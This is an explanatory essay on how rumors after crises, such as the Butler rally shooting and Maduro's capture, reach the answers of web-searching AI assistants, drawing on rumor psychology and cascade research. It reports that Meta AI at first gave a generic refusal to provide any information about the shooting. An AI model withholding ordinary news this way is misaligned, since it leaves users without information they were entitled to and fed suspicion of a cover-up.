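# How rumors after crises affect what web-searching AI assistants say

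## What is a rumor, and how does an AI assistant answer a question about today's news?

A rumor is a claim that circulates before it has been verified, and it may turn out to be true or false. Attacks, disasters and outbreaks of war produce many rumors because people want explanations before anyone can check them. A growing number of these people now ask an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI that writes answers in ordinary language, often after searching the web. In the first hours after an event, guesses and fabrications appear online alongside the first accurate reports, so an assistant can repeat a false claim or dismiss a true report as a hoax.

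Meta AI made the second mistake in July 2024. On July 13, a gunman shot at Donald Trump, then a former president, at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, and wounded him in the ear. In the following days, Meta AI gave no answer to some people who asked about the shooting and told a few that it had never happened. Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice president for global policy, wrote in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024) that language models answer from their training data, which predated the shooting. He said Meta had at first programmed the assistant to give a generic reply that it could not provide any information, because so much confusion and conspiracy theory was circulating. Meta later updated the replies, which he conceded "we should have done" sooner. He attributed the denials to "hallucinations", the industry's word for fluent statements with no basis.

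The generic reply is an example of abstention, an assistant's refusal or failure to give a substantive answer. It led some users to accuse Meta of hiding the assassination attempt, as the PolitiFact fact-checkers Cercone and Swann (2024) reported. Širovnik (2024), at the fact-checking outlet Logically Facts, quoted another user who saw "the erasure of history in real time". She also cited a Business Insider test in which ChatGPT answered that there was "no evidence or credible reports" of an attempt on Trump's life in Butler.

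Kaplan's explanation holds for language models in general, but he did not say whether Meta AI searched the web before it produced the denials. Three months before the rally, Meta's *Meet Your New Assistant* (2024) had advertised that Meta AI could fetch real-time information from across the web, and Axios' *Meta releases new AI models and updates AI assistant* (2024) named Google and Bing as the suppliers. So the assistant had a way of finding out about the shooting. Users would have read much the same answer whether or not it searched. If it did not, the model was making up an answer about an event missing from its training data. If it did, it may have picked up the posts, which Kaplan mentions, claiming that the attempt never took place.

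A model that cannot look anything up cannot tell a real new event from a made-up one, because its training data contains neither. This is why assistants need live search. OpenAI launched search in ChatGPT in the autumn of 2024, and by early 2026 every major assistant advertised a similar feature.

### Rumor, misinformation, disinformation, conspiracy theory

Scholars still disagree about how to define rumor. *Could This Be True?* (Starbird, Spiro and colleagues, 2016), a study of Twitter posts about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings and a 2014 hostage siege in Sydney, reviews several definitions. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who studied rumor in the 1940s, defined it as a proposition passed from person to person without standards of evidence. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani saw rumor as a tool a group uses to work out what is going on around it. Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia add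 that such statements arise amid ambiguity or danger and help people manage risk. None of these definitions requires a rumor to be false.

After the shooting at Trump's rally in July 2024, a rumor spread that his campaign had asked for more security beforehand and that the Secret Service had refused. Associated Press' *Minutes after Trump shooting, misinformation started flying. Here are the facts* (2024) reported that the agency's spokesman called this "absolutely false" the next day. The Secret Service later admitted that it had refused some earlier requests for extra protection. Anyone who searched the web on July 14 would have found a flat official denial of a rumor that was partly true.

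In *Rumors Have Rules* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2023), Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird cite the theory that COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak as another claim that people wrongly labeled misinformation when it could still have been true. They argue that such mistakes damage authorities' credibility. They prefer the word "rumor" for new claims because responders can use it before they know whether a claim is true or what its author intended.

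Misinformation is false content, whether or not the person sharing it knows it is false. Before the authorities named the gunman in Butler, photographs of two other people circulated widely as pictures of him. Many of the people who shared them probably believed they showed the gunman.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. Wardle and Derakhshan's *Information disorder* (2017), a report for the Council of Europe, defines it by intent to harm instead, which usually covers the same cases. An altered photograph of Trump among his Secret Service agents may be an example. Someone changed the original, taken by the Associated Press photographer Evan Vucci, so that the agents smiled. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) shows the two versions side by side. Whoever altered the photograph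 knew that the agents had not been smiling but may have meant it as a joke, and it is disinformation only if they meant to deceive. Fact-checkers correctly marked the fake as altered, and Meta's matching software then put the same warning on Vucci's genuine photograph because the two were almost identical.

A conspiracy theory explains an event by "the machinations of powerful people, who attempt to conceal their role", as the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) put it in *Conspiracy Theories*. Such a theory can be true, as the philosopher David Coady (2018) argues against them in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*. *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* gives the example of the Gunpowder Plot, which the British public generally accepts as a genuine conspiracy.

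Two rival conspiracy theories appeared within hours of the rally. Some people on the left said Trump had staged the shooting, citing the picture of him with his fist raised as evidence. Some of his supporters said the Secret Service had failed on purpose, on the White House's orders, and pointed to videos of agents moving audience members before the shots.

These terms overlap because they describe different things about a claim: whether anyone has checked it, whether it is false, what the person spreading it wants, and what kind of explanation it gives. The story that Trump staged the shooting was a conspiracy theory from the start and a rumor as long as it was unverified. It was misinformation when a sincere believer posted it and disinformation when someone pushed it through fake accounts. Cyabra, an Israeli technology firm, estimated that 45% of the accounts using hashtags such as #stagedshooting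 were inauthentic, but this figure doesn't cover accounts that spread the story without those hashtags.

### From the question to the cited answer

A retrieval-grounded assistant searches for documents and writes its answer from them. Suppose that a user asks one, the morning after an attack, why the attack was staged. This is a leading question, one that takes a claim for granted. Starbird and colleagues distinguished leading questions from open questions, which seek information. They often found leading questions in rumor posts, where people used them to build up a theory or cast doubt on one. Wording made a difference to Meta AI's answers in July 2024. A newspaper had asked it whether the Trump assassination was fictional, and the technology site Gizmodo pointed out that there had been only an attempt. When Gizmodo's reporter asked whether the attempt was real, Meta AI described the shooting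 correctly.

The model then decides whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, the model searches for recent events, current prices and anything else that may have changed. It answers without searching when a request involves established facts, creative writing or small talk. Searching takes time and money (Anthropic charges developers $10 per thousand searches), so companies use automated routing to limit it.

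The routing that decides whether an assistant searches the web can fail during breaking news. On January 3, 2026, hours after United States forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several assistants about the raid. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen." Wired called this expected behavior from a model whose training data ended in September 2024. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). They put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, and it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers attributed the difference to the decision to search. Their argument rules out old training data as the whole explanation. However, a single repeat cannot show whether the routing varies from moment to moment or whether something else had changed,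 such as the amount of news coverage.

Claude and Google's assistant did better in Wired's test and got the raid right, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. The answer from Perplexity, an AI search company, was worse in one respect because it treated a true report as a rumor, suggesting that any sensational claims the user had seen "likely originate from misinformation". A Perplexity spokesman said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computing power on it.

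When the model searches, it writes its own queries. Google's developer guide shows Gemini turning the question "Who won the euro 2024?" into the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a process with more than one search. For a question about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, ChatGPT might first search for CCR8 drug development in general, read the results, and then search for a single compound. The first results can therefore affect what the assistant searches for next. If a user asks why an attack was staged and the first results are posts about staging, the assistant may search for more of them. ChatGPT may also use what it has saved about the user when it writes a query, so two people who ask the same question may get different searches.

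A search engine then compares the queries with its index and returns pages from the evidence pool, meaning all the pages and posts about the event that a search could return at that moment. The pool is smaller than the web. OpenAI asks publishers to allow its crawler if they want to be eligible for ChatGPT's results, so when a newspaper blocks the crawler, the results may come from other sites instead. Developers who build on Claude can narrow the pool further by listing allowed or blocked domains.

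Ranking puts the results in order. OpenAI says its ranking uses "multiple factors" intended to favor relevant and reliable information, but does not list them. Ranking cannot promote a reliable page that nobody has written yet, so when a topic has few reliable pages, a situation known as a data void, unreliable pages appear near the top.

The chosen documents then go into the model's context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. Claude receives each result's title, address and content, along with the date when the site was last updated. That date is a poor guide to the age of a claim, since a page updated this morning may still contain yesterday's mistake. In Anthropic's basic version, every result enters the window. In newer versions, Claude first writes a short program that removes irrelevant material. A false post about the attack in question easily passes this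 filter because it is relevant.

The model then writes its answer from the user's question, the documents in its context window and what it learned in training. Anthropic describes this process in three steps and Google in five, and neither list includes a separate step for checking whether the retrieved pages are true. Any weighing of sources happens as the model writes.

Citations link parts of an answer to web pages. In Google's example, the sentence reporting that Spain beat England 2-1 links to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence, about Spain's record fourth title, links to UEFA, the body that runs European football. Claude's citations include up to 150 characters quoted from the source. Readers can use citations to trace a sentence to its source, but an assistant can cite a page that repeats a rumor as easily as one that reports a fact. OpenAI warns that results and citations "can be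 incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises users to open the source and check its date.

### Minutes by search, months by training

A rumor can reach an assistant's answer by two routes, one much faster than the other. The faster route is retrieval, through which a post can appear in an answer within minutes, as soon as the search engine has indexed it. The post can disappear almost as quickly, once better pages outrank it or its author deletes it.

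The other route is training. A developer gathers text, much of it from the web, up to a date called the training cutoff, then trains and tests a model and releases it some months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1, 2026, a gap of two to three months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026.

The gap between a model's training data and the news widens the longer people use the model. The ChatGPT version that denied Maduro's capture was about fifteen months behind the news. Cutoffs also vary between models from the same company. Anthropic's June 2026 help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Claude Fable 5 with data up to January 2026 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with data only to July 2025. The four models listed first in Anthropic's *Models overview* in November 2026, including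 Claude Fable 5.2, all had a June 2026 cutoff. If someone had asked one of them that month about an attack in October, its training data would have contained nothing about the attack, and its answer would have depended entirely on the search.

Training data that extends past an event may include both the rumor and its correction, since fact-checkers have usually had time to publish by then. What a model learned in training doesn't change when a newspaper corrects its page, but search results do. The main thing to know about an answer on today's news is therefore what the available sources said when the question was asked.

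Four quantities from research on rumors can help describe that state. Ambiguity is how far the available evidence leaves open what happened, and Allport and Postman's "basic law of rumor" multiplies it by how much the matter means to the listener. Anxiety is the fear or unease that drives people to seek explanations and pass them on. Starbird and colleagues list it, along with uncertainty, among the preconditions of rumor. Cascade size is the number of accounts that shared a post, either directly or by resharing someone else's share. Correction lag is the time between a false claim's first appearance and its first published correction. A search during that interval can find the claim but not the correction.

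## Why do crises produce rumors and conspiracy theories?

Allport and Postman developed their "basic law of rumor" during the Second World War, when stories about shipping losses and military waste worried the United States government. The law is R ~ i × a, where R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject and a is the ambiguity of the evidence. A crisis raises both i and a. For example, an attack matters to everyone nearby, and for some hours nobody can say who did it.

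Because the terms multiply, no rumor occurs if either one is zero, however large the other is (Oh, Kwon and Rao, 2010, *An Exploration of Social Media in Extreme Events*). A family that has lost its electricity cares a lot about the cause, but if it can see a tree lying across the power line, it has nothing to speculate about.

In the spring of 1954, drivers in Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their windshields, a case Spiro and Starbird retell in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The drivers blamed vandals, then sand fleas or cosmic rays, and finally fallout from US hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. Within a week, people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were finding pits too. Invented scores from 0 to 10 illustrate the effect of multiplying ambiguity by importance. An ordinary pit is hard to explain (ambiguity 8) but hardly matters (importance 1), so the product is 8. Once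 people suspect fallout, importance rises to 8 and the product to 64, although nobody has learned anything new about the pits. When scientists refute the leading theories, ambiguity falls to 1 and the product to 8. Adding the terms instead would give 9, 16 and 9, a much smaller rise and fall.

The real rumor did fade almost as fast as it had grown, but one episode isn't enough to show that the relation is a product rather than a sum. In his 1960s encyclopedia article *Rumor*, Shibutani wrote that nobody had ever demonstrated the exact relationship, though he thought the formula had the right variables. Allport and Postman had adapted it from earlier work on how people predict events rather than from counts of rumors.

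After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, rumors claimed that the fleet was "wiped out" and that Washington was hiding the extent of the damage. "The Basic Psychology of Rumor," a 1945 paper by Gordon Allport and Leo Postman that appears in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), describes a survey that asked about 200 college students whether the losses were greater than the Navy Secretary, Frank Knox, had reported. On February 20, 1942, 68% said they were. Three days later, President Roosevelt broadcast a speech denying the rumors. Two days after that, in a similar group of students, about two thirds of those who had missed the speech believed the losses were greater, compared with roughly 44% of those who knew of it. Students who followed the speech may have trusted Roosevelt more to begin with, so it may not explain the whole difference. The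 doubts about Knox's report had some basis, because it left out battleships that sank at their moorings, and the Navy published a fuller account only in December 1942.

Allport and Postman distinguished three reasons evidence can be ambiguous: no news arrives, reports conflict, or people distrust whoever is reporting. An official statement can resolve the ambiguity when news is missing, but it may do nothing when people distrust the source.

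### Rosnow's four terms

Importance proved hard to measure, so the psychologist Susan Anthony replaced it with anxiety. She reasoned that people may struggle to say how important a rumor is, but that a rumor that makes them anxious must matter to them. In *Anxiety and Rumor* (Anthony, 1973), she used a standard questionnaire to sort four eight-person groups into anxious and calm, then gave a rumor to one member of each group. The anxious groups passed it on more often. Members of all four groups rated the topics as about equally important, which suggests that anxiety has an effect separate from importance.

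In 1991 Ralph Rosnow, another psychologist, reviewed this research and proposed that rumors come from a combination of four factors. Personal anxiety is a person's apprehension, which may be a lasting trait or a reaction to the event. General uncertainty is doubt that many people share about what is going on. Outcome-relevant involvement is how much the result matters to the person, and it replaces importance in the original law. Credulity, which the original law lacked, is how far the person believes the rumor. Rosnow did not claim that the four factors simply multiply.

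There is good evidence that rumors spread more among people with a personal stake in the subject. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumor in a girls' school about why the principal had suddenly taken some students out of class. When the matter was important to the girls, they passed on the planted rumor far more and also invented more new ones. In the 1940s, a rumor spread in a housing project that a worker setting up a nursery school was a communist. Leon Festinger and his colleagues found that 62% of the residents with children aged one to five had heard it, compared with 28% of the others. Some of that gap may exist just because parents of small children talk to each other.

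The evidence on anxiety is mixed. In *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, half of the 24 students watched a classmate fail an oral test, which made them nervous, and they repeated rumors more eagerly than the other half. *The Effects of Personality Traits on Online Rumor Sharing*, a survey of Chinese university students, links fear of COVID-19 to sharing rumors online. But *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2006), which studied a student's sudden death from meningitis and the sniper shootings around Washington, DC, typically found no overall effect of how anxious a rumor made people. It mainly compared the rumors that one person had heard, while earlier research had compared one person with another. These results could both hold if anxious people pass on more rumors in general without picking out the most frightening ones.

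Belief in a rumor was a better predictor of whether people passed it on. Pezzo and Beckstead found that belief had a strong effect in both emergencies, and the strongest effect for the rumors that caused the most anxiety. This goes against the older idea that very frightened people stop caring whether a story is plausible. The evidence suggests that people in danger are more likely to pass on frightening rumors if they believe them.

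### When official news runs out

Officials sometimes increase uncertainty in an emergency by falling silent, and Shibutani based his account of rumor on such moments. He argued that when something unexpected happens, people first look for news from the sources they normally rely on. If those sources don't supply enough, people question each other, pool what they know and settle on the explanation that seems most plausible. He called the result "improvised news". On this view, anything that slows official news, such as censorship or broken telephone lines, will produce more rumors.

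Allport and Postman were more pessimistic. In their laboratory experiments, one person heard a description of a picture and passed it on to a second, who told a third, and so on. After five or six retellings about 70% of the details had gone, and they concluded that a rumor is never a valid guide to belief. Shibutani answered with observations from outside the laboratory. Theodore Caplow, who studied American soldiers in the South Pacific, found that many rumors grew more accurate as they spread, because the men checked what they heard and stopped listening to unreliable informants. Schachter and Burdick found no distortion of a rumor they planted. The laboratory subjects, by contrast, could not ask questions, and nothing they passed on affected their lives. Shibutani concluded that groups judge reports critically when excitement is mild, but in a catastrophe accept whatever fits the prevailing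 fear or anger. His account therefore also makes the first hours after an attack the worst case, although Pezzo and Beckstead's finding about belief suggests that people still use some judgment.

DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, combine the two traditions by defining rumors as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation". "Instrumentally relevant" means that the claim is useful to the people who share it, such as a warning among people living below a dam that it is about to burst. "Unverified" means that the evidence is weak, no matter who makes the claim. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media reported killings and rapes in New Orleans on the word of the mayor and the police chief, but the reports later proved unsubstantiated. A rumor can also be true, as in the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, when one rumor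 correctly held that the energy that destroyed the city came from splitting small particles.

Nickolas Jones, Roxane Cohen Silver and colleagues surveyed almost 4,000 students days after a gunman had put their campus into a two-hour lockdown (UC Irvine, 2017). They also coded the rumors that appeared on Twitter over the five hours around the lockdown. People posted and retweeted rumors most during a 90-minute gap in updates from campus authorities. Anyone who searched for news in that gap would have found plenty of guesses but nothing new from the university. Students who had seen more conflicting information also reported more distress.

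The timing fits Shibutani's account, but the silence lasted for most of the lockdown, when students had the most reason to be afraid. The study cannot separate the effect of the silence from that of fear, and each probably increases the other. In his dissertation, *A Big Social Media Data Approach to Studying the Psychological Impact*, Jones also analyzed tweets from Hawaii, where the authorities sent a false missile warning to everyone's phone in January 2018. They took 38 minutes to withdraw it, and in that time the anxiety people expressed on Twitter rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes. If waiting for news makes people anxious, Rosnow's terms are not independent. The delay also lengthens the correction lag for false claims.

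### Which factor matters most on Twitter?

Oh, Agrawal and Rao (2013), in *Community Intelligence and Social Media Services*, compared several of these factors using tweets from the 2008 terrorist attacks in Mumbai, Toyota's recalls of millions of cars in 2010 and a 2012 shooting at a Seattle café. Oh (2013), in *Three Essays on the Role of Social Media in Social Crises*, reports that student coders who did not know the hypotheses read 3,500 tweets from each event. They marked whether each tweet was a rumor and whether it had each of five features: no clear source, the writer's personal involvement, anxiety, doubtful or conflicting content, and being addressed to a particular user. They classified about 35% of the Mumbai tweets, 32% of the Toyota tweets and 19% of the Seattle tweets as rumors.

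The researchers then ran a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds that a tweet is a rumor while holding the other features constant. A positive coefficient means higher odds. The odds ratio, in parentheses in the table, is the number the odds are multiplied by. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Feature of the tweet | Mumbai attacks | Toyota recalls | Seattle shooting |
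| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clear source | 1.444 (4.24) | 1.509 (4.52) | 1.387 (4.00) |
| Personal involvement | 0.530 (1.70) | 0.766 (2.15) | 0.337 (1.40) |
| Anxiety | 0.341 (1.41) | 0.464 (1.59)* | 0.262 (1.30) |
| Doubtful or conflicting content | 0.100 (1.11)* | 0.194 (1.21)* | −0.104 (0.90)* |
| Addressed to a particular user | −1.114 (0.33) | 0.142 (1.15)* | −0.114 (0.89)* |

By the regression's estimate, a Mumbai tweet with none of the five features had about a 20% chance of being a rumor, and one that only lacked a source had about a 52% chance. The odds ratio of 4.24 for a missing source therefore corresponds to a probability about 2.6 times as high. In all three events, a missing source had the strongest association with rumor, followed by involvement and then anxiety. Doubtful content made no clear difference, and Oh explains that these tweets were mostly questions, which few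 readers would take for reports. Messages to particular users were mostly about private matters, such as whether a friend was safe.

The first feature's top place in this ranking is less secure than it looks, because its link to rumors was partly built into the coding. The coders' instructions defined a rumor as a relevant, factual tweet that gives no person, source or data to back it up. They defined the first feature as giving no outside source, or expressing distrust of one. If the coders had applied both definitions strictly, no tweet with a clear source could have counted as a rumor, and the odds ratio would have been infinite. The ranking of involvement above anxiety does not have this problem, but coders could only see anxiety that people wrote down, and only 77 of the Toyota tweets expressed any.

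The study also doesn't show what makes rumors spread. It counted a tweet as a rumor no matter how many people shared it, so the coefficients only describe what rumors look like. Oh suggests that anxiety mattered more in older research because neighbors and classmates trust each other and don't ask for sources, while strangers on Twitter do ask. That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not measure trust.

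### Why some rumors accuse hidden plotters

Many crisis rumors don't blame anyone. One rumor about Hiroshima, that the Allies had destroyed the city with a fine mist of gasoline, was just a wrong guess about the weapon. But blame is common. Of 1,000 rumors collected across the United States in 1942, 66% expressed hostility toward some group, usually an ally, a minority or the government, and only 25% expressed fear. A conspiracy theory goes further and attributes the event to a secret plan.

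One explanation is that people want to feel in control. DiFonzo and Bordia separate active control, such as leaving town because of a rumor about a dam, from secondary control, which means interpreting a bad event in a way that makes it easier to bear. Believing in a plot could offer some of each, since plotters can be exposed and a planned disaster may be easier to bear than a random one. Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky tested the idea in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (2008). People they had made to feel powerless saw more patterns in random images and suspected conspiracies more readily. But Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder could not reproduce the effect on pattern perception in 2018, and when Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt pooled the experiments on conspiracy belief in 2020, they found no reliable overall effect of losing control. The experiments don't currently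 support the idea, but it may still be right about crises, because remembering a helpless moment in a laboratory is much milder than living through an attack.

Another explanation is that people expect large events to have large causes, so a lone gunman seems too small a cause for a president's death. Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques found in 1979 that students thought a conspiracy more likely when an assassin killed the president than when he missed. But they suggested that the students were reasoning sensibly, because if people believe that groups are better than loners at killing presidents, a successful attempt is evidence of a group. Neither explanation easily accounts for the theory that Trump staged the Butler shooting, because that theory depended on his survival.

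More evidence supports distrust of officials as a cause. DiFonzo and Bordia report that citizens of Soviet-bloc countries, who distrusted the official press, routinely relied on rumor for their news, and that people who believe in conspiracy theories today show a similar distrust of official media. Distrust also explains why a conspiracy theory can survive an official denial, since people who suspect officials would expect them to deny it if they were guilty. But these are correlations, and believing in a plot gives people a reason to distrust the authorities, so distrust and belief may each increase the other. Distrust is also sometimes justified. The students who doubted Knox's figures in 1942 were right to, and so were some of the people who doubted the Secret Service's first denial after the Butler shooting.

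When people are distrustful, their existing suspicions often determine whom they accuse. The German troops who invaded Belgium in 1914 expected no resistance, and the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics shocked them. Rumors spread among them that Catholic priests were inciting civilians to murder and that church towers hid machine guns. Shibutani, drawing on a study from 1916, explains that the soldiers were interpreting events through their beliefs about French irregular fighters in the war of 1870. Allport and Postman saw something similar in laboratory experiments in which people retold descriptions of pictures. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while he argued with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments, the final retelling put the razor in the Black man's hand. Allport and Postman could not tell whether hatred or merely a familiar stereotype had caused the change.

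People also have a motive to accuse outsiders when an event reflects badly on their own group. DiFonzo and Bordia give the example of the false story that Israel's secret service warned 4,000 Jews to stay away from the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. They argue that the story shielded some Muslims from the uncomfortable fact that all the attackers were Muslim fundamentalists. They do not test this explanation, but it fits the Butler theories, in which some people on each side of American politics blamed the other side.

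If old suspicions shape new accusations, some conspiracy theories should be predictable. Spiro and Starbird make this argument about the toxic train wreck in East Palestine, Ohio, and suggest that responders could have looked at what people said after earlier oil spills and chemical accidents. In 2022 they and their colleagues built a checklist for judging which election rumors were likely to go viral. It covers Allport and Postman's two terms, importance and ambiguity, along with trust in official information and features of the rumor itself, such as novelty, emotional force, repetition and convincing evidence. It also covers whether ordinary people can join in, as drivers did in 1954 when they went outside to inspect their windshields. The checklist is based on decades of research, but Spiro and Starbird illustrate it with past cases and do not report how often it has correctly identified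 viral rumors in advance.

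## How far does a false rumor spread before it is corrected?

Researchers usually measure how far a rumor has spread by counting reshares, because social media platforms record which account made each one and when. Suppose that, minutes after an explosion in her city, Ana posts that it was a bomb. Ben, Carla and Dev reshare her post. Ella and Farid reshare it from Carla's page, and then Grace reshares it from Farid's.

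Ana's post and its reshares form one cascade. Its size is seven accounts, counting Ana. Its depth is three, because the longest chain, from Ana through Carla and Farid to Grace, has three steps. Its breadth at each distance from Ana is the number of accounts there, which is three at one step, two at two steps and one at three. Researchers report the largest of these, so the maximum breadth is three.

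Cascades of the same size can have very different shapes. If all six people had reshared directly from Ana, the depth would be one and the breadth six, while a chain in which each person reshared from the one before would have a depth of six and a breadth of one. Structural virality measures this difference as the average number of steps between two accounts in the cascade. It is about 1.7 for the direct reshares, 2.2 for the cascade in the example and 2.7 for the chain.

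### Do false claims spread further than true ones?

The best-known evidence comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which studied Twitter from its start in 2006 until 2017. The researchers took claims that six fact-checking sites had investigated and searched for replies that linked to one of those sites. They then traced each reply to the tweet it answered and collected that tweet's retweets, which together form a cascade. This produced about 126,000 cascades involving some 3 million people. Many cascades carried the same claim, and Science News put the number of separate stories at about 2,400.

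False claims spread further and faster than true ones in every subject, including terrorism and natural disasters, and the gap was widest in politics. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. They never spread more than ten steps from the original post, whereas a few false ones went beyond 19.

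Follower counts and activity don't explain the difference, since people spreading false claims had fewer followers and tweeted less than people spreading true ones. After adjusting for such characteristics of the original poster, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false claim was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. (They used logistic regression, as Oh and colleagues did for the Mumbai tweets, so the 70% probably refers to odds rather than probability.) Automated accounts sped up the spread of true and false claims about equally. False claims were more novel, meaning they differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Vosoughi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets, though it is also on Spiro and Starbird's checklist for viral rumors.

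Much of this result can be explained by cascade size. Large cascades have more room to be deep and broad than small ones, so if false cascades are larger, they will usually be deeper and broader too. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared only true and false cascades of equal size in the same data, and the differences in shape disappeared. For example, if a true story and a false one had both reached 100 people, their patterns of spread were indistinguishable (Stanford News, *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread*, 2021). The method can detect real differences, because cascades of petitions, videos, pictures and news still differed from each other after the same matching.

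Juul's lecture slides, *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, use an epidemic model to explain why a more infectious claim could produce larger cascades without changing how common each shape is among cascades of the same size. People who have the claim can pass it to others until they lose interest. The next event is a pass with probability p or a loss of interest with probability 1 − p. A cascade of four people takes three passes and four losses of interest, so every possible order of those seven events has the same probability, p³(1 − p)⁴. The order of events and who passes the claim to whom determine the cascade's shape. A more infectious claim has a higher p, which makes large cascades more common, but it changes the probability of every four-person cascade by the same factor, so each shape is as common among them as before.

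The matched data are therefore consistent with people passing on true and false claims in the same way, but passing on false ones more often. The reanalysis still supports the findings that false cascades grow larger and that any one person is more likely to share a false claim, but not the idea that falsehood has its own pattern of spread. A platform or search engine could not identify a false claim from the shape of its cascade.

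Some smaller differences between the spread of true and false rumors may remain after controlling for cascade size. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (Pröllochs and Feuerriegel, 2022) applied this control and analyzed individual retweets instead of whole cascades. Compared with retweets of true claims, retweets of false claims attracted relatively fewer further retweets as the rumor aged, but relatively more as their distance from the original post increased.

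Distance from the original post is hard to measure, however. Twitter's data credit every retweet to the first poster, so Grace would appear to have reshared directly from Ana. Vosoughi and colleagues had to infer the missing links from the timing of retweets and from who followed whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt 28,062 of their cascades under other plausible assumptions. In cascades of more than about 100 accounts, fewer than a fifth of all the links in the two versions appeared in both. The true links are unknown, so nobody can tell which version is right. Measurements of size are much more reliable, since they only require counting accounts.

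DeVerna and colleagues also had to exclude 84,221 cascades, about two thirds of the total, because they contained no retweets. The famous comparison between the spread of truth and falsehood therefore describes only the minority of rumor posts that get retweeted. It also covers only claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate. To test whether this selection affected the findings, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check 13,240 other cascades that the team's rumor-detection software had found, and got nearly identical results.

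### Before and after a rumor is settled

The Twitter data sorted claims by their final verdict, which nobody has in the first hours of a crisis. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016) studied what people did before the verdict was known. In 2014 and 2015, journalists on their team tracked five breaking news stories, including the hostage siege in Sydney, the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings plane crash. They also tracked four specific rumors, such as a report that the footballer Michael Essien had caught Ebola.

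The journalists identified widely retweeted tweets that carried rumors and, where they could, the tweet that settled each one. The researchers then analyzed a sample of 330 threads, each made up of a rumor tweet and its replies, totaling 4,842 tweets. The rumors proved true in 159 threads and false in 68, and remained unverified in 103.

The median true rumor took about two hours to settle, and the median false one took more than 14. One good confirmation is often enough to settle a true report, but a denial needs evidence that something did not happen. When Vladimir Putin stayed out of public view for ten days in March 2015, rumors that he was dead persisted until he reappeared. The real delays are probably longer than these medians, because the journalists found a tweet that settled the rumor for only 129 of the 227 threads whose rumors proved true or false, and some of the rest may have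 been settled after the team stopped collecting data.

Before a rumor was settled, tweets about it drew a burst of retweets in their first minutes, which faded within 20 minutes. The most retweeted tweets were early ones supporting a rumor that was still unconfirmed. Once a rumor was proved true or false, tweets supporting it got far fewer retweets in either case. Tweets denying a rumor got the fewest at every stage. People seem to have lost interest in a rumor once it was settled, and to have had little interest in spreading the correction.

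Replies were somewhat better, but denials outnumbered support only after a false rumor had been debunked. Before a rumor was resolved, people tended to support it whether it was true or false. An earlier study cited by Zubiaga and colleagues counted 44, 18 and 5 supporting tweets per denial for three false rumors about the Boston Marathon bombings. Other researchers found one denial per supporting tweet for false rumors after a 2010 earthquake in Chile, so Twitter users do sometimes correct each other.

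Zubiaga and colleagues found that among early tweets supporting an unverified rumor, the ones that proved true got more retweets than the ones that proved false, which seems to contradict Vosoughi and colleagues. But the two samples differ a lot. For the largest events, Zubiaga and colleagues included only tweets with at least 100 retweets, which excluded the small cascades that make up most of the other dataset. Zubiaga and colleagues also compared rumors within a few events, where early true reports may come from news organizations with huge followings. False reports may not always spread more than true ones in the first hours after an attack.

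The same data suggest that false rumors are hard to spot by how well sourced they look. While a rumor was unresolved, most tweets taking a position on it offered evidence, such as a link, a picture or a quotation. The median share was 89% for rumors that proved false and 85% for those that proved true. Accounts with a high ratio of followers to accounts followed, most of them news organizations, tended to support rumors whether or not the rumors later held up. An assistant that prefers established outlets and pages with links may therefore still pick up a false report on the first day.

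### Measuring the correction lag

Some corrections are very quick. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, false reports that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded lasted less than an hour, according to *Hoaxy* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2016). Over about three months from October 2015, their system, also called Hoaxy, collected roughly 1.29 million tweets linking to 71 fake-news sites and 155,000 linking to six fact-checking sites. The patterns of tweet volume over time matched best when the fact-checking tweets trailed the fake news by about 13 hours.

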